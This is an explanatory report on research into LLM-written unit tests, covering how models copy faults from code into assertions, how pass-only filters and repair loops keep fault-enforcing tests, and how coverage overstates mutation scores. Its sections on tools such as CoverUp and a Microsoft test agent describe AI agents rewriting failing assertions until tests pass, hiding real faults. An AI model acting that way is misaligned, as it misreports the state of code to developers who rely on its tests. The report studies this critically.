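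### Faulty code compared with its repair

Zhao and colleagues did this for 318 Java methods, which cover 233 real faults from all 17 projects in Defects4J. They used eleven models from 2025 or shortly before, two of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. Every prompt contained either the faulty or the repaired version of the method, along with some of its surroundings, such as the fields, constructor and other methods of its class. The researchers then ran the generated tests on both versions.

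| Code in the prompt | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

These are averages over the 13 settings, with roughly 3,500 tests per setting for each version. The percentages are low because most tests never reach the fault. Even with faulty code in the prompt, nearly three in five tests were weak. Among tests that passed on one version and failed on the other, 57% expected the faulty result when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with 5% when it had seen the repaired code.

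On average, a setting produced at least one fault-enforcing test for 62 of the 318 faulty methods and at least one fault-revealing test for 45. The models differed a good deal. Given faulty code, Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote 157 fault-revealing tests and 80 fault-enforcing ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 36 fault-revealing tests and 130 fault-enforcing ones.

The 8.51% for repaired code doesn't show what a test generator could achieve in practice, because someone looking for a fault doesn't have the repair yet. A model could also produce fault-revealing tests from repaired code without any insight into what the program should do, just by copying the behavior of the code it sees. Given the repaired shipping function, such a model writes a test that 50 gives 0, which fails on the faulty function and so counts as fault-revealing. Given the faulty function, it writes a fault-enforcing test instead.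 Zhao and colleagues use the repaired code only to show how much worse the tests are when they are generated from faulty code. They add that earlier studies, which generated tests from correct code, probably overestimated how many faults such tests would find.

### Why better test writers copied more faults

Settings that wrote more fault-revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write more fault-enforcing tests from faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share. The share is the better guide because the 0.90 partly reflects how many tests each model wrote, which ranged from about 2,500 to 4,900. Even the 0.72 is a rough estimate, since there were only 13 settings and some were the same model run twice. The reasoning settings fit the pattern, with a higher share of fault-revealing tests from repaired code than the other settings (8.99% against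 7.96%) and a higher share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (4.61% against 2.94%).

Copying a fault into a test takes some skill, which may explain the correlation. To write the wrong assertion for `StringUtils.equals`, a model has to compare two different types of object and correctly predict that `String`'s comparison will return false. A model that compares only two ordinary strings writes a weak test, and one that traces the code badly may write an invalid one. When the code is correct, the same skill at choosing inputs and tracing code produces a correct, useful test.

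Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that models which understand code better are easier to mislead, but they did not measure understanding separately. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how much faulty code harms its tests. The two results are compatible because writing a program from a description and tracing an existing program are different skills. The studies also used different models and different measures of harm.

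### The effect on a model's probabilities

A fault-enforcing test could also arise by accident, from a miscalculation that happens to match the fault. To check whether the code itself makes such tests more likely, Zhao and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models assign to text. A language model gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on everything before it. For a test T made of |T| tokens, with code C in the prompt, they computed the average log-probability per token:

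S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The score is negative, and a score closer to zero means the model assigns the test a higher probability. Three open models scored the tests, once with the faulty code in the prompt and once with the repaired code. Each model scored only tests written by models from other developers, to avoid bias toward its own style.

| Scoring model | Fault-enforcing tests: faulty code, then repaired | Fault-revealing tests: faulty code, then repaired |
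|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21, then −1.31 | −1.30, then −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59, then −1.75 | −1.75, then −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29, then −2.43 | −2.50, then −2.42 |

All three models assigned higher probability to fault-enforcing tests when given the faulty code, and to fault-revealing tests when given the repaired code. A difference of 0.10 in log-probability per token accumulates over the length of a test, making a 50-token test e⁵, or about 150, times as probable.

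This supports the idea that the code steers the model toward the faulty answer. But the score averages over every token, including names and set-up lines, so it doesn't isolate the answer. A test that a model wrote from the faulty code may also match that code in other ways.

### Writing the code first and the tests afterwards

People made the faults in Defects4J, but developers now often ask a model for a program and then ask the same model for tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this order of work with five smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

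The researchers had each model attempt the tasks in three Python benchmarks ten times and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong output. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. If several faulty programs for a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. The faults studied are therefore hard to find and were made by the models themselves.

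In one condition, the model received the conversation in which it had produced the faulty program, followed by a request for unit tests. In the other, it received only the task description in a new conversation, as if it were writing the tests before the code. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing, judged against the benchmark's reference solution.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. All five models did worse when they wrote the tests after the code, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini.

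The researchers also put the program directly into the prompt, without the earlier conversation. Adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by 13 points on average. Then removing the description lowered it by only another 2 points, which was not statistically significant. In Huang and colleagues' data, the description made a larger difference when faulty code was present, possibly because they picked their faulty programs at random and did not remove the easy ones.

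#### What doesn't explain the gap

Models did not write more tests when working from the description. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, wrote 4,374 tests from descriptions and 4,727 after the code. Line coverage was above 95% for every model in both conditions, so the tests written from descriptions did not run more of the program either.

Konstantinou and colleagues also distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference produce different outputs when it runs, whatever output the test expects. Tests written from the description often had the lowest triggering rate, yet they detected the most faults. Tests written with the code in view often triggered the fault but missed it because their assertions were wrong. The researchers didn't inspect the assertions directly, but copying the faulty program's behavior into them would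 produce this pattern.

With the code in the prompt, the researchers tried having the models summarize the program first, reason step by step about the expected behavior, or answer a series of questions to check their finished tests. On average, fault detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. With the checking questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, almost twice as many as it wrote from descriptions, but found fewer faults.

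These methods still give the model the faulty program, which it can mistake for a guide to the right answer. A model can reason carefully from `order > 50` and correctly conclude that the function returns 5 for an order of 50. To identify 5 as wrong, it has to give another source more weight than the code.

Poorer descriptions didn't remove the advantage either. For the MBPP benchmark, the researchers weakened each task description in three ways, one of which was to make the wording vaguer. Tests written from these versions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the description and the code together. However, MBPP has been public since 2021, so the models may know many of its tasks well enough to fill in what a vague description leaves out.

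#### The faults that a description doesn't help to find

Even the better order of work missed about three quarters of the faults. The model had already got each of these tasks wrong when writing the program, and it can misread the description the same way in a new conversation. Exposing hard-to-find faults also takes unusual inputs, which a description may not suggest. The 25% detection rate depends heavily on which faults were chosen and would probably be higher for a random sample of the models' mistakes.

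The set-up was also more likely than many tools to keep fault-revealing tests, because the researchers let the models repair only compilation errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that test generators commonly repair or discard tests that fail on the current code.

The comparison is a reason for coding agents to keep the test writer from seeing the code, but it used small, self-contained programs, each with a description. It doesn't show what to do when the code is the only record of what a program is meant to do.

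### Replacing the code with a description

Zhao and colleagues tried to recover a description from the code itself. A model first reads the faulty method and writes a docstring describing its purpose, without quoting the code. It then writes tests from the docstring in a new prompt, which omits the method's code but keeps its signature and the information about the surrounding class.

The researchers compared this prompt with three others. The figures are averages over the same 13 settings, and the last column shows how many of the 318 methods had at least one test that revealed the fault.

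| The prompt contains | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with a revealed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

Adding the description while keeping the code changed very little, which agrees with Konstantinou and colleagues' findings on task descriptions. Removing the code produced a larger gain.

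With neither the code nor a description, the models had to guess what the method should do from its name and its class. They still revealed faults in 55 methods, compared with 45 when they were given the code. But the guesses were often wrong, and 43% of the tests passed on neither version of the program, compared with 19% when the models had the description.

A description written from faulty code can still lead to correct tests, because a summary leaves out detail and the fault is often a detail. A model that describes `StringUtils.equals` is likely to write that it compares the contents of two pieces of text, because the name and parameters suggest this. The description then omits the call to the wrong `equals` method and the faulty answer that call produces.

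#### Looking for faults before writing the description

The method improved further when the model first had to look for logical mistakes and missing safeguards in the code and then describe a corrected version. On average, 1.91% of tests were now fault-enforcing and 4.98% were fault-revealing, and the tests revealed faults in 87 methods.

One method in the data builds the HTML for a tooltip. The faulty version inserts the tooltip's text without escaping it (converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML). The first kind of description mentioned escaping only as something to do before calling the method, and the tests based on it included three that enforced the fault and none that revealed it. The second kind stated that the method itself escapes the text, and five of the resulting tests revealed the fault.

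The same analysis helped little when the code stayed in the prompt. When models were told to look for faults and then write tests as if they had fixed them, on average 3.85% of their tests enforced a fault and 3.06% revealed one, almost exactly the same as when they were given only the code. So the models could often describe the right behavior, but they did not reliably test for it when the prompt included the faulty code.

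The advantage of descriptions also held when models revised their tests. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues returned error messages to the model over three rounds. Revision added an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 fault-revealing ones with the faulty code in the prompt, compared with 18 fault-enforcing and 36 fault-revealing ones with the description.

#### How often the fault survives in the description

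Two people read the descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had written after looking for faults, 318 from each model.

| What the description does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct behavior | 62% | 47% |
| Keeps the fault | 15% | 21% |
| Neither | 23% | 32% |

When a description repeated the fault, the tests often did too. Such descriptions made up less than a quarter of the total, but over half of the methods with a test that enforced the fault had one (24 of 43 for Gemini and 23 of 40 for Qwen). Most of the faults that the tests revealed were in methods with a correct description (80 of 100 for Gemini and 55 of 86 for Qwen).

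Even when a model described the intended behavior correctly, its tests often missed the fault. Gemini wrote 198 correct descriptions, and its tests revealed the fault in 80 of those cases, or 40%. For Qwen, the figure was 36%. In the remaining cases, the model's tests didn't distinguish the faulty method from the repaired one.

#### Costs and doubts

Since nobody knows in advance whether a method is faulty, the technique also has to work on correct code. On correct code, it raised the average share of tests that fail from 37% to 39%, a measure that seems to include tests that don't compile. The increase was larger for some models, from 31% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32% to 41% for Grok-4. Looking for faults also encourages a model to invent them. On faulty code, the share of invalid tests rose from about 16% to 18%.

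A more serious doubt is that a model describing `StringUtils.equals` correctly may be recalling the library instead of inferring what the faulty code was for. The projects in Defects4J are public and widely used, and the models have probably seen the repaired code and its documentation in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models are not just recalling memorized tests, because the results improved when a rewritten description replaced the original code. But the models may still remember what the methods do. The researchers accept that the approach may work less well on private or highly specialized software, where a model knows too little to infer the intended behavior.

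### When more code improved the answers

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, report a seemingly opposite result: models wrote better assertions when they were given more of the faulty program. They used 36 faults from Java projects, all more recent than the training data of the two models they tested, StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini. For each fault, they took a test known to reveal it, removed the assertions and asked the model to write new ones. They counted a completed test as a success if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

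In the table, the last column divides the number of successes by the number of completed tests that compiled.

| Context besides the unfinished test | Success | Compiled | Success among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 49.4% | 83% |
| The faulty method | 40.4% | 59.2% | 68% |
| The whole class, including the faulty method | 53.6% | 76.3% | 70% |

Much of the benefit of seeing the class came from making tests compile. A model that has seen only an unfinished test has to guess which methods exist and what arguments they take. Among the tests that compiled, the success rate was highest when the model hadn't seen the code. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because tests that compile without any context are likely to be the easy ones, but it suggests that more code helped the model write valid Java and didn't help it find the right answer. In the studies with small Python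 functions, compiling was hardly an obstacle, so seeing the code couldn't provide the same benefit.

Compilation explains only part of the results, though. The fall in the last column comes largely from StarCoder and from prompts that asked GPT-4o-mini to reason in steps. When GPT-4o-mini got a plain request and the whole class, 97% of its tests that compiled were successes, so the faulty code hardly misled it.

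The unfinished tests probably protected it, because developers had written them to catch these very faults and had left clues to the right answer. One fault is in jsoup, a library for handling web pages. A method that copies a list of permitted HTML attributes fails to make the copy independent, so a later change to the original also changes the copy. The test for this fault, whose name ends in `noSideEffectOnAttributes`, makes a copy, adds an attribute to the original and then needs an assertion about the copy. A reader can tell from this that the copy should not have changed. The comment above the faulty method also calls it a "deep copy", meaning an independent one. In the 2024 experiment, test names like this one made models noticeably better at judging assertions. A model that writes a whole test from faulty code has no partial test to work from, so it must also come up with an input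 that reveals the fault.

The two groups also studied different questions. Bodicoat and colleagues varied how much faulty code the model saw but never showed it the repaired code, so they could not measure the effect of the fault itself. Zhao and colleagues kept information about the class in every prompt and varied the method under test. Together, the results favor giving a model the context around a method, along with any names and comments that reveal its purpose, but not the method's own code.

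There is little evidence for the first half of that advice. The 13-point gain from adding the class to the method amounts to about five of the 36 faults, and both models were old when the paper appeared. Bodicoat and colleagues also didn't test a class with the faulty method's code removed, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the rest of the class alone.

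## Keeping only the tests that pass: how wrong tests enter a project and stay

Most test generators run each test on the current code and keep only those that pass. A fault-enforcing test passes on the faulty code, so the generator keeps it.

### How the filter works

Meta built an influential version of this filter into TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to those its engineers have already written. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the three conditions each new test must meet. It must first build, then pass five times in a row on the current code, and finally run code that no existing test runs. The repeated runs remove flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Of 32,531 attempts to write a test for Facebook or Instagram, only about 4% produced one that met all three conditions.

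Alshahwan and colleagues knew that a failing test might have found a fault, but they discarded failing tests because a wrong assertion was more likely and their tool couldn't distinguish the two cases. This reason to filter still applies to newer models. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* suggests that wrong expected answers are the main reason why tests that compile still fail, so developers who had to investigate every failure would waste a lot of time.

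Other tools try to repair a failing test before discarding it. They return the error message to the model, usually with the code under test, and ask for a correction. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes one such tool, MockMill, which repeats this until all tests pass or it reaches a limit. MockMill is explicitly based on the assumption that a failure comes from the test, not the code. *KTester* (2025) also returns assertions to the model when they don't match the program's output.

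The four tests from the start of the report give the following results on the faulty shipping function, which charges 5 for an order of 50.

| Test | Result on the faulty function | If the tool discards failures | If the tool repairs failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 (fault-revealing) | fails | lost | may become "50 gives 5" |
| 30 gives 4 (invalid) | fails | lost | may become "30 gives 5" |
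| 80 gives 0 (weak) | passes | kept | kept |
| 50 gives 5 (fault-enforcing) | passes | kept | kept |

Discarding failing tests removes every test that reveals a fault, because such a test fails on the faulty code. Repairing failing tests can fix the invalid ones, but it can also do more damage than discarding them, because it may keep the one input that exposes the fault and replace the correct expected output with a wrong one.

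The coverage condition doesn't help, because orders of 80 and 50 take different branches of the faulty function, so both surviving tests add coverage. A coverage tool records which code ran, not whether the expected answer is right. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) notes that such a tool may even count code that ran before an assertion failed. In a July 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues found that the strong correlation they had measured between coverage and fault detection on correct code did not hold for faulty code.

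Filtering discards the failures, which were evidence about the code, and keeps passes that, as with recorded output, are no evidence of correctness. How much the tool loses by doing this depends on how often the code is faulty. Suppose that half of all generated tests fail on correct code and 60% fail on faulty code. If 2% of functions are faulty, only 2.4% of the failures come from faulty functions, and discarding them all is easy to defend. If 40% of functions are faulty, as might happen with a model's first drafts, 44% of the failures come from faulty functions. Some of those failures would still come from invalid tests, but a developer would want to look at them.

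### Three tools on students' programs

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran three tools on 287 faulty Python programs from an introductory course at the National University of Singapore. At the time, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent, an open-source tool modeled on TestGen-LLM, discarded failing tests and told the model to avoid writing similar ones. CoverUp tried to repair failing tests. CoverAgent and CoverUp both used GPT-4o.

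The researchers ran each tool's final suite on the student's program and on a reference solution.

| Final suite | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on the faulty program | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails on both | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Fails only on the reference solution | 12 | 171 | 62 |
| No suite produced | 0 | 0 | 196 |

The zeros for the two filtering tools result from their design, but both tools had written useful tests. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that failed on the student's program and passed on the reference, which was 27% of all the tests it rejected for failing. CoverUp rejected 400 such tests, or 63% of those it rejected for failing.

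Mathews and Nagappan emphasize that 60% of CoverAgent's final suites and 68% of CoverUp's enforced a fault, compared with 4% of Copilot's. This overstates the difference. A filtered suite goes in the fourth row if it contains even one fault-enforcing test, but a Copilot suite with such a test goes in the second row if it also contains a failing test. Up to 78 of Copilot's 287 suites, or 27%, could therefore contain a fault-enforcing test. CoverUp's 68% is also based on only 91 suites, because the tool produced nothing for most of the programs.

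Copilot probably did better because the exercises were simple enough for a model to guess what the function should do. It could still copy a fault from the code into a test. Given a function named `find_sum` that returned `a + b + 1`, it wrote a test that expects the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4. Keeping only the tests that pass therefore adds to an error that models already make when they write tests from faulty code.

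The researchers also tried a real fault that had remained in SymPy, a mathematics library, for more than three years. SymPy's Morse code for the digit 1 was missing its leading dot. CoverAgent and CoverUp both discarded the tests that encoded a 1, so their final suites did not reveal the fault.

### What tools do with failing tests now

CodiumAI, the company behind CoverAgent, renamed itself Qodo in 2024. That December, it announced that PyTorch Image Models, a widely used machine learning library, had accepted 15 tests from a tool built on CoverAgent. This shows that filtered tests get into popular projects, though nothing suggests that these tests were wrong. The company has since shifted its main business from generating tests to reviewing code, according to Real Python's *Qodo*.

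Copilot has moved toward the loop that the other two tools used. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Testing for .NET Brings AI-powered Unit Tests to Visual Studio* (2026) explains that Copilot's testing feature for C#, generally available since February 2026, builds and runs its tests, tries to fix any failures, and repeats this until the results are stable. In Microsoft's training page *Extend tests with ghost text and fix failing tests*, the agent also applies fixes and reruns the tests until they pass.

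A newer Microsoft agent for many programming languages has a more explicit policy. According to Microsoft's *From generated code to trusted code with a unit-test agent* (2026), the agent reads the source code when an assertion is wrong and corrects the test, and it never changes the program while generating tests. Tessl's *code-testing-agent*, a copy of the agent's instructions as of August 2026, attributes most failures to wrong expected values and therefore tells the agent to read the program "to understand correct behavior" and then fix the assertion. If the program is faulty, these steps change a test that reveals the fault into one that passes only while the fault remains.

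Microsoft reports that the agent completed 140 of 152 tasks on an internal benchmark, compared with 120 for ordinary Copilot. A task counted as complete only if the repository built, all tests passed, and the agent had added at least one test and removed none. An agent that found a bug in a repository's code and left the failing test in place would therefore have failed the task. The agent also considers small changes to the code that ought to make its tests fail. This can expose assertions that check too little, but like any mutation analysis, it treats the current code as correct.

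*Test existing code with AI*, a guide for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, gives the opposite advice. It tells developers to take expected results from requirements, to keep any test that exposes a defect, and not to accept a changed expected value merely because it makes a test pass. Developers can write these rules into the agent's standing instructions, but the guide warns that this doesn't enforce them and that someone still has to review the changes.

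So the pass-only rule is still common but no longer universal. None of these descriptions measures how often a current product turns a correct test into a wrong one.

### Faults inserted into 145 pull requests

Student exercises have no history, so they can't show what happens to a wrong test after a project accepts it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026). They used 145 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers reviewed and accepted. There were 50 from SciPy (a scientific computing library), 50 from Qiskit (IBM's quantum computing software) and 45 from pandas (a data analysis library). The researchers treated the merged code as correct.

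They then made 60,780 mutants of the functions that the pull requests had changed and of neighboring methods in the same classes. They dropped every mutant that the project's own tests caught, since a developer would presumably have noticed such a fault before merging. To exclude mutants that behave like the original, they showed a model both versions and kept the mutant only if the model could write a test that distinguished the two within eight attempts.

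For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code, and the differences between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass on the faulty code. A normal tool would have thrown away a test that still failed after six turns. The researchers kept these tests, because otherwise they could have found only weak and fault-enforcing ones.

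| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests account for much of the total. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%. But the gap appeared in all three projects and in most of the pull requests.

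A normal tool would have kept only the fault-enforcing and weak tests. Of those, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and none revealed it. The tool would have discarded the failing tests, of which 11% to 14% revealed the fault and the rest were invalid.

These last figures partly support the design of TestGen-LLM. Every program in the experiment was faulty, yet at least 86% of the tests that still failed at the end were wrong. But by then the model had spent up to six turns trying to make each test pass, so it may already have rewritten some correct assertions. CoverUp's rejected tests were much better, but they were for easier programs.

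#### A test that expects an error

In SciPy pull request 20284, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. The test therefore passes now and will fail once the fault is repaired. An error on default settings should make a reader suspicious, but the test makes it look intended.

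Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. Tests that expected an error don't account for the whole gap, because among the remaining tests, fault-enforcing ones were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

#### How much of this is the filter's doing

Charoosaei and colleagues name two causes: the model takes the faulty code as a guide to the right answer, and the tool accepts only tests that pass. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because every test went through the same revision loop. They suggest repeating the experiment without requiring tests to pass.

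Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiment with Defects4J provides a rough comparison, since tests there did not have to pass on the code that the model saw. With the faulty method in the prompt, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by only about 1.3 to 1. The larger ratio here is consistent with the loop making matters worse, but the two studies also differ in language, models and type of fault.

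#### What the percentages apply to

The table's figures of 8% to 17% are the share of fault-enforcing tests among those generated for code that already contains a fault the project's tests missed, not among all generated tests. If one pull request in twenty contained such a fault, about 40 to 85 of every 10,000 generated tests would be fault-enforcing, and a test report would not distinguish them from the rest.

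The faults are also artificial. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests dealt with obvious, unrealistic mutations. They also kept only faults that a model could detect, which excluded some of the hardest ones. Both facts suggest that the fault-revealing share would be lower for real mistakes.

A stronger model might recognize more faults, or it might trace the faulty code more accurately and write tests that enforce more of them. The second possibility is plausible because better test writers also copied more faults in the Defects4J results. The experiment can't show which would happen, since it used only Claude Haiku 4.5.

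### What happens to the tests after merging

The researchers followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, 49 in the longest case. At each step, they inserted the same fault into the new version of the project and ran the test with and without the fault.

| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test still enforced the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
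| Developers had rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| Test came to detect the fault | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| A developers' test failed on the fault at some later point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because the last row is a separate check. The 0.4% for pandas is seven tests, all of which detected the fault only because later changes to the surrounding code made the faulty version crash.

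The tests' survival isn't surprising, because nobody in this simulation had a reason to edit them. The faults were never in the real projects, so developers couldn't find them and users couldn't report wrong results. The survival figures of 83% to 91% show that ordinary development rarely removes such a test by accident, but they don't measure how long a real fault would last.

The figures for developers' tests are more informative, but they have the same problem. SciPy's developers later wrote tests that would have exposed over a third of the faults that the original tests had missed. But the developers were working with correct code. If the code had contained the fault, they might have noticed it while writing the test, or adjusted the test to match the code. The median follow-up was also only four to nine months, depending on the project.

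#### Many faults at once

A project that regularly merges generated tests could collect several of these faults and the tests that enforce them. To simulate this, the researchers started with one pull request and went through later ones in sequence. At each, they added a randomly chosen fault and its test if one was available, with at most one fault per file. They ran 246 sequences, and the longest ended with up to 24 faults in the code.

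At the end of a sequence, an average of 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. In 44,974 runs, the presence of the other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault only 55 times. The developers' tests caught 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. These are minimum figures, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present and the researchers couldn't attribute those failures to any one fault.

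Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately adverse stress test, not a model of how real faults accumulate. It adds a fault whenever possible, and nobody ever fixes one. It still shows that wrong expectations don't conflict with each other as they pile up, so a project can't rely on conflicts to expose them.

When a developer repairs the code and a fault-enforcing test then fails, they have to work out whether the repair broke something or the test was wrong. A developer who trusts the test may undo the repair. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that such tests tend to inhibit repairs.

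### When recording current behavior makes sense

Tests that record what a program does now can still be very useful. Another Meta tool, TestGen, uses no language model. It records the objects an app handles while running and turns the records into unit tests. Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues (2024) report in *Observation-based unit test generation at Meta* that 518 of these tests had run 9.6 million times and found 5,702 faults, an average of 11 per test. The researchers also examined 16 problems that had delayed the launch of an Instagram app and concluded that such tests would have caught 13 of them earlier. Developers change large apps constantly, and most changes aren't supposed to alter what the existing code does, so tests that record its behavior catch many unintended changes.

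*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes what a test kept because it passes can guarantee. Let R be the current version of the program and R′ a possible next version.

- A test is hardening if it passes on R and there is some R′ on which it fails and ought to fail.
- A test is strong hardening if, in addition, it ought to pass on R.

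A fault-enforcing test can meet the first definition, since it would also rightly fail if a later change made the function crash, but it can't meet the second. The pass-only filter checks that a test passes on R but not whether it should. Harman and colleagues call relying on tests that must pass on the current version the "Regression Only Trap", because these tests can't catch faults that the version introduces or faults that were already there.

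The paper illustrates the difference with a product record whose list of suppliers should start empty. In Python, the assertion `assertTrue(not locs)` passes if `locs` is an empty list, but also if a faulty program has set `locs` to `None`, meaning there is no list. This test could still catch a later change that adds a supplier by mistake. If the current program has the `None` fault, however, the test is hardening without being strong. An assertion that the list exists and has length zero would fail now and reveal the fault.

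Recording a program's current behavior is a sound way to protect correct behavior when someone has a reason to trust the recorded answers beyond the fact that the code produced them. At Meta, engineers confirm that the behavior each proposed test records is correct. Years of use can also be a reason to trust the answers, but a weaker one, since SymPy's Morse code was wrong for more than three years.

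The recorded answers don't have to be right if the aim is only to keep behavior the same. A programmer who reorganizes the shipping function without meaning to change its prices wants to know about any difference, even one that corrects an old mistake. The test that 50 gives 5 works well for this, as long as everyone reads its failure as "the price changed" and not as "the new price is wrong". The test becomes a problem when it stays in the suite and later developers mistake it for a requirement.

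It also matters which version of the code the expected answers come from. When Charoosaei and colleagues ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request, the old code showed the faulty behavior in only 0.2% of the cases they could compare. A tool that recorded the old version's behavior and tested the new version against it would therefore have produced hardly any of these wrong assertions, and it could have caught faults that changed existing behavior. But it would have had nothing to record for a new feature, whose expected answers have to come from a description or from a person who knows what the feature is for.

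## Which faults generated tests catch and which they miss

A test with the right expected answer still misses a fault that its input doesn't trigger. Such weak tests were the largest group in the experiment with 145 pull requests, making up 41% to 70% of the tests depending on the project. They do no harm on their own, but a developer who sees dozens of them pass may conclude that the program is thoroughly tested.

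### Running a line without triggering its fault

Suppose the shipping function has two tests. One checks that shipping costs 5 on an order of 30, and the other checks that shipping is free on an order of 80. Together they run the function's only line and both outcomes of its condition, so a coverage tool reports 100% line and branch coverage. But both tests still pass if `>=` is changed to `>`, because neither uses an order of exactly 50.

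Adding more tests of the same sort helps less than one might expect. If a tester picks ten whole-number orders at random between 0 and 100, the tests will include an order of 50 less than 10% of the time, though nearly all such suites will have full coverage.

A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault changes something the program computes, and an assertion fails because of the change. Coverage measures only the first of these conditions. The test with the order of 80 runs the faulty comparison, but 80 is above 50, so the comparison gives the same result with either operator. A test that calls the function on 50 gets the wrong result, 5, but still passes if it asserts only that the result is a number.

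Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, describe a Java method that checks dates. The method rejects any day below 1, and a mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so it also rejects the first of the month. The model they used, Llama 3.3 70B, tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days from 2 upwards, which both accept. A test for 1 April would have exposed the mutant.

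For another method, the model's tests had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. The paper identifies no other case like this, so it doesn't show how large the gap between coverage and mutation score usually is.

### Measured mutation scores

Wang and colleagues compared a plain prompt, EvoSuite, and their own tool, MUTGEN, on 204 Java methods. MUTGEN shows the model which mutants the model's tests have missed. Of the methods, 104 came from a Java version of the HumanEval benchmark and 100 from solutions to medium and hard problems on the programming site LeetCode.

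| Test writer | HumanEval: line coverage | HumanEval: mutation score | LeetCode: line coverage | LeetCode: mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3, plain prompt | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 with MUTGEN | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

The three have nearly the same coverage, but their mutation scores differ by up to 30 points. The researchers left out methods on which both EvoSuite and MUTGEN detected every mutant, so all the scores are somewhat lower than they would be on an unselected set.

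On more complicated code, generated tests often don't reach the fault. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,909 public Python functions with many branches, for which they found no tests in a large public collection of code. Twelve open models with up to 33 billion parameters wrote five tests per function, one at a time. Together, the five tests ran only 45% of the lines and 30% of the branches. The average mutation score was 20% after one test and 40% after five, with final scores ranging from 21% for Gemma 3 4B to 56% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

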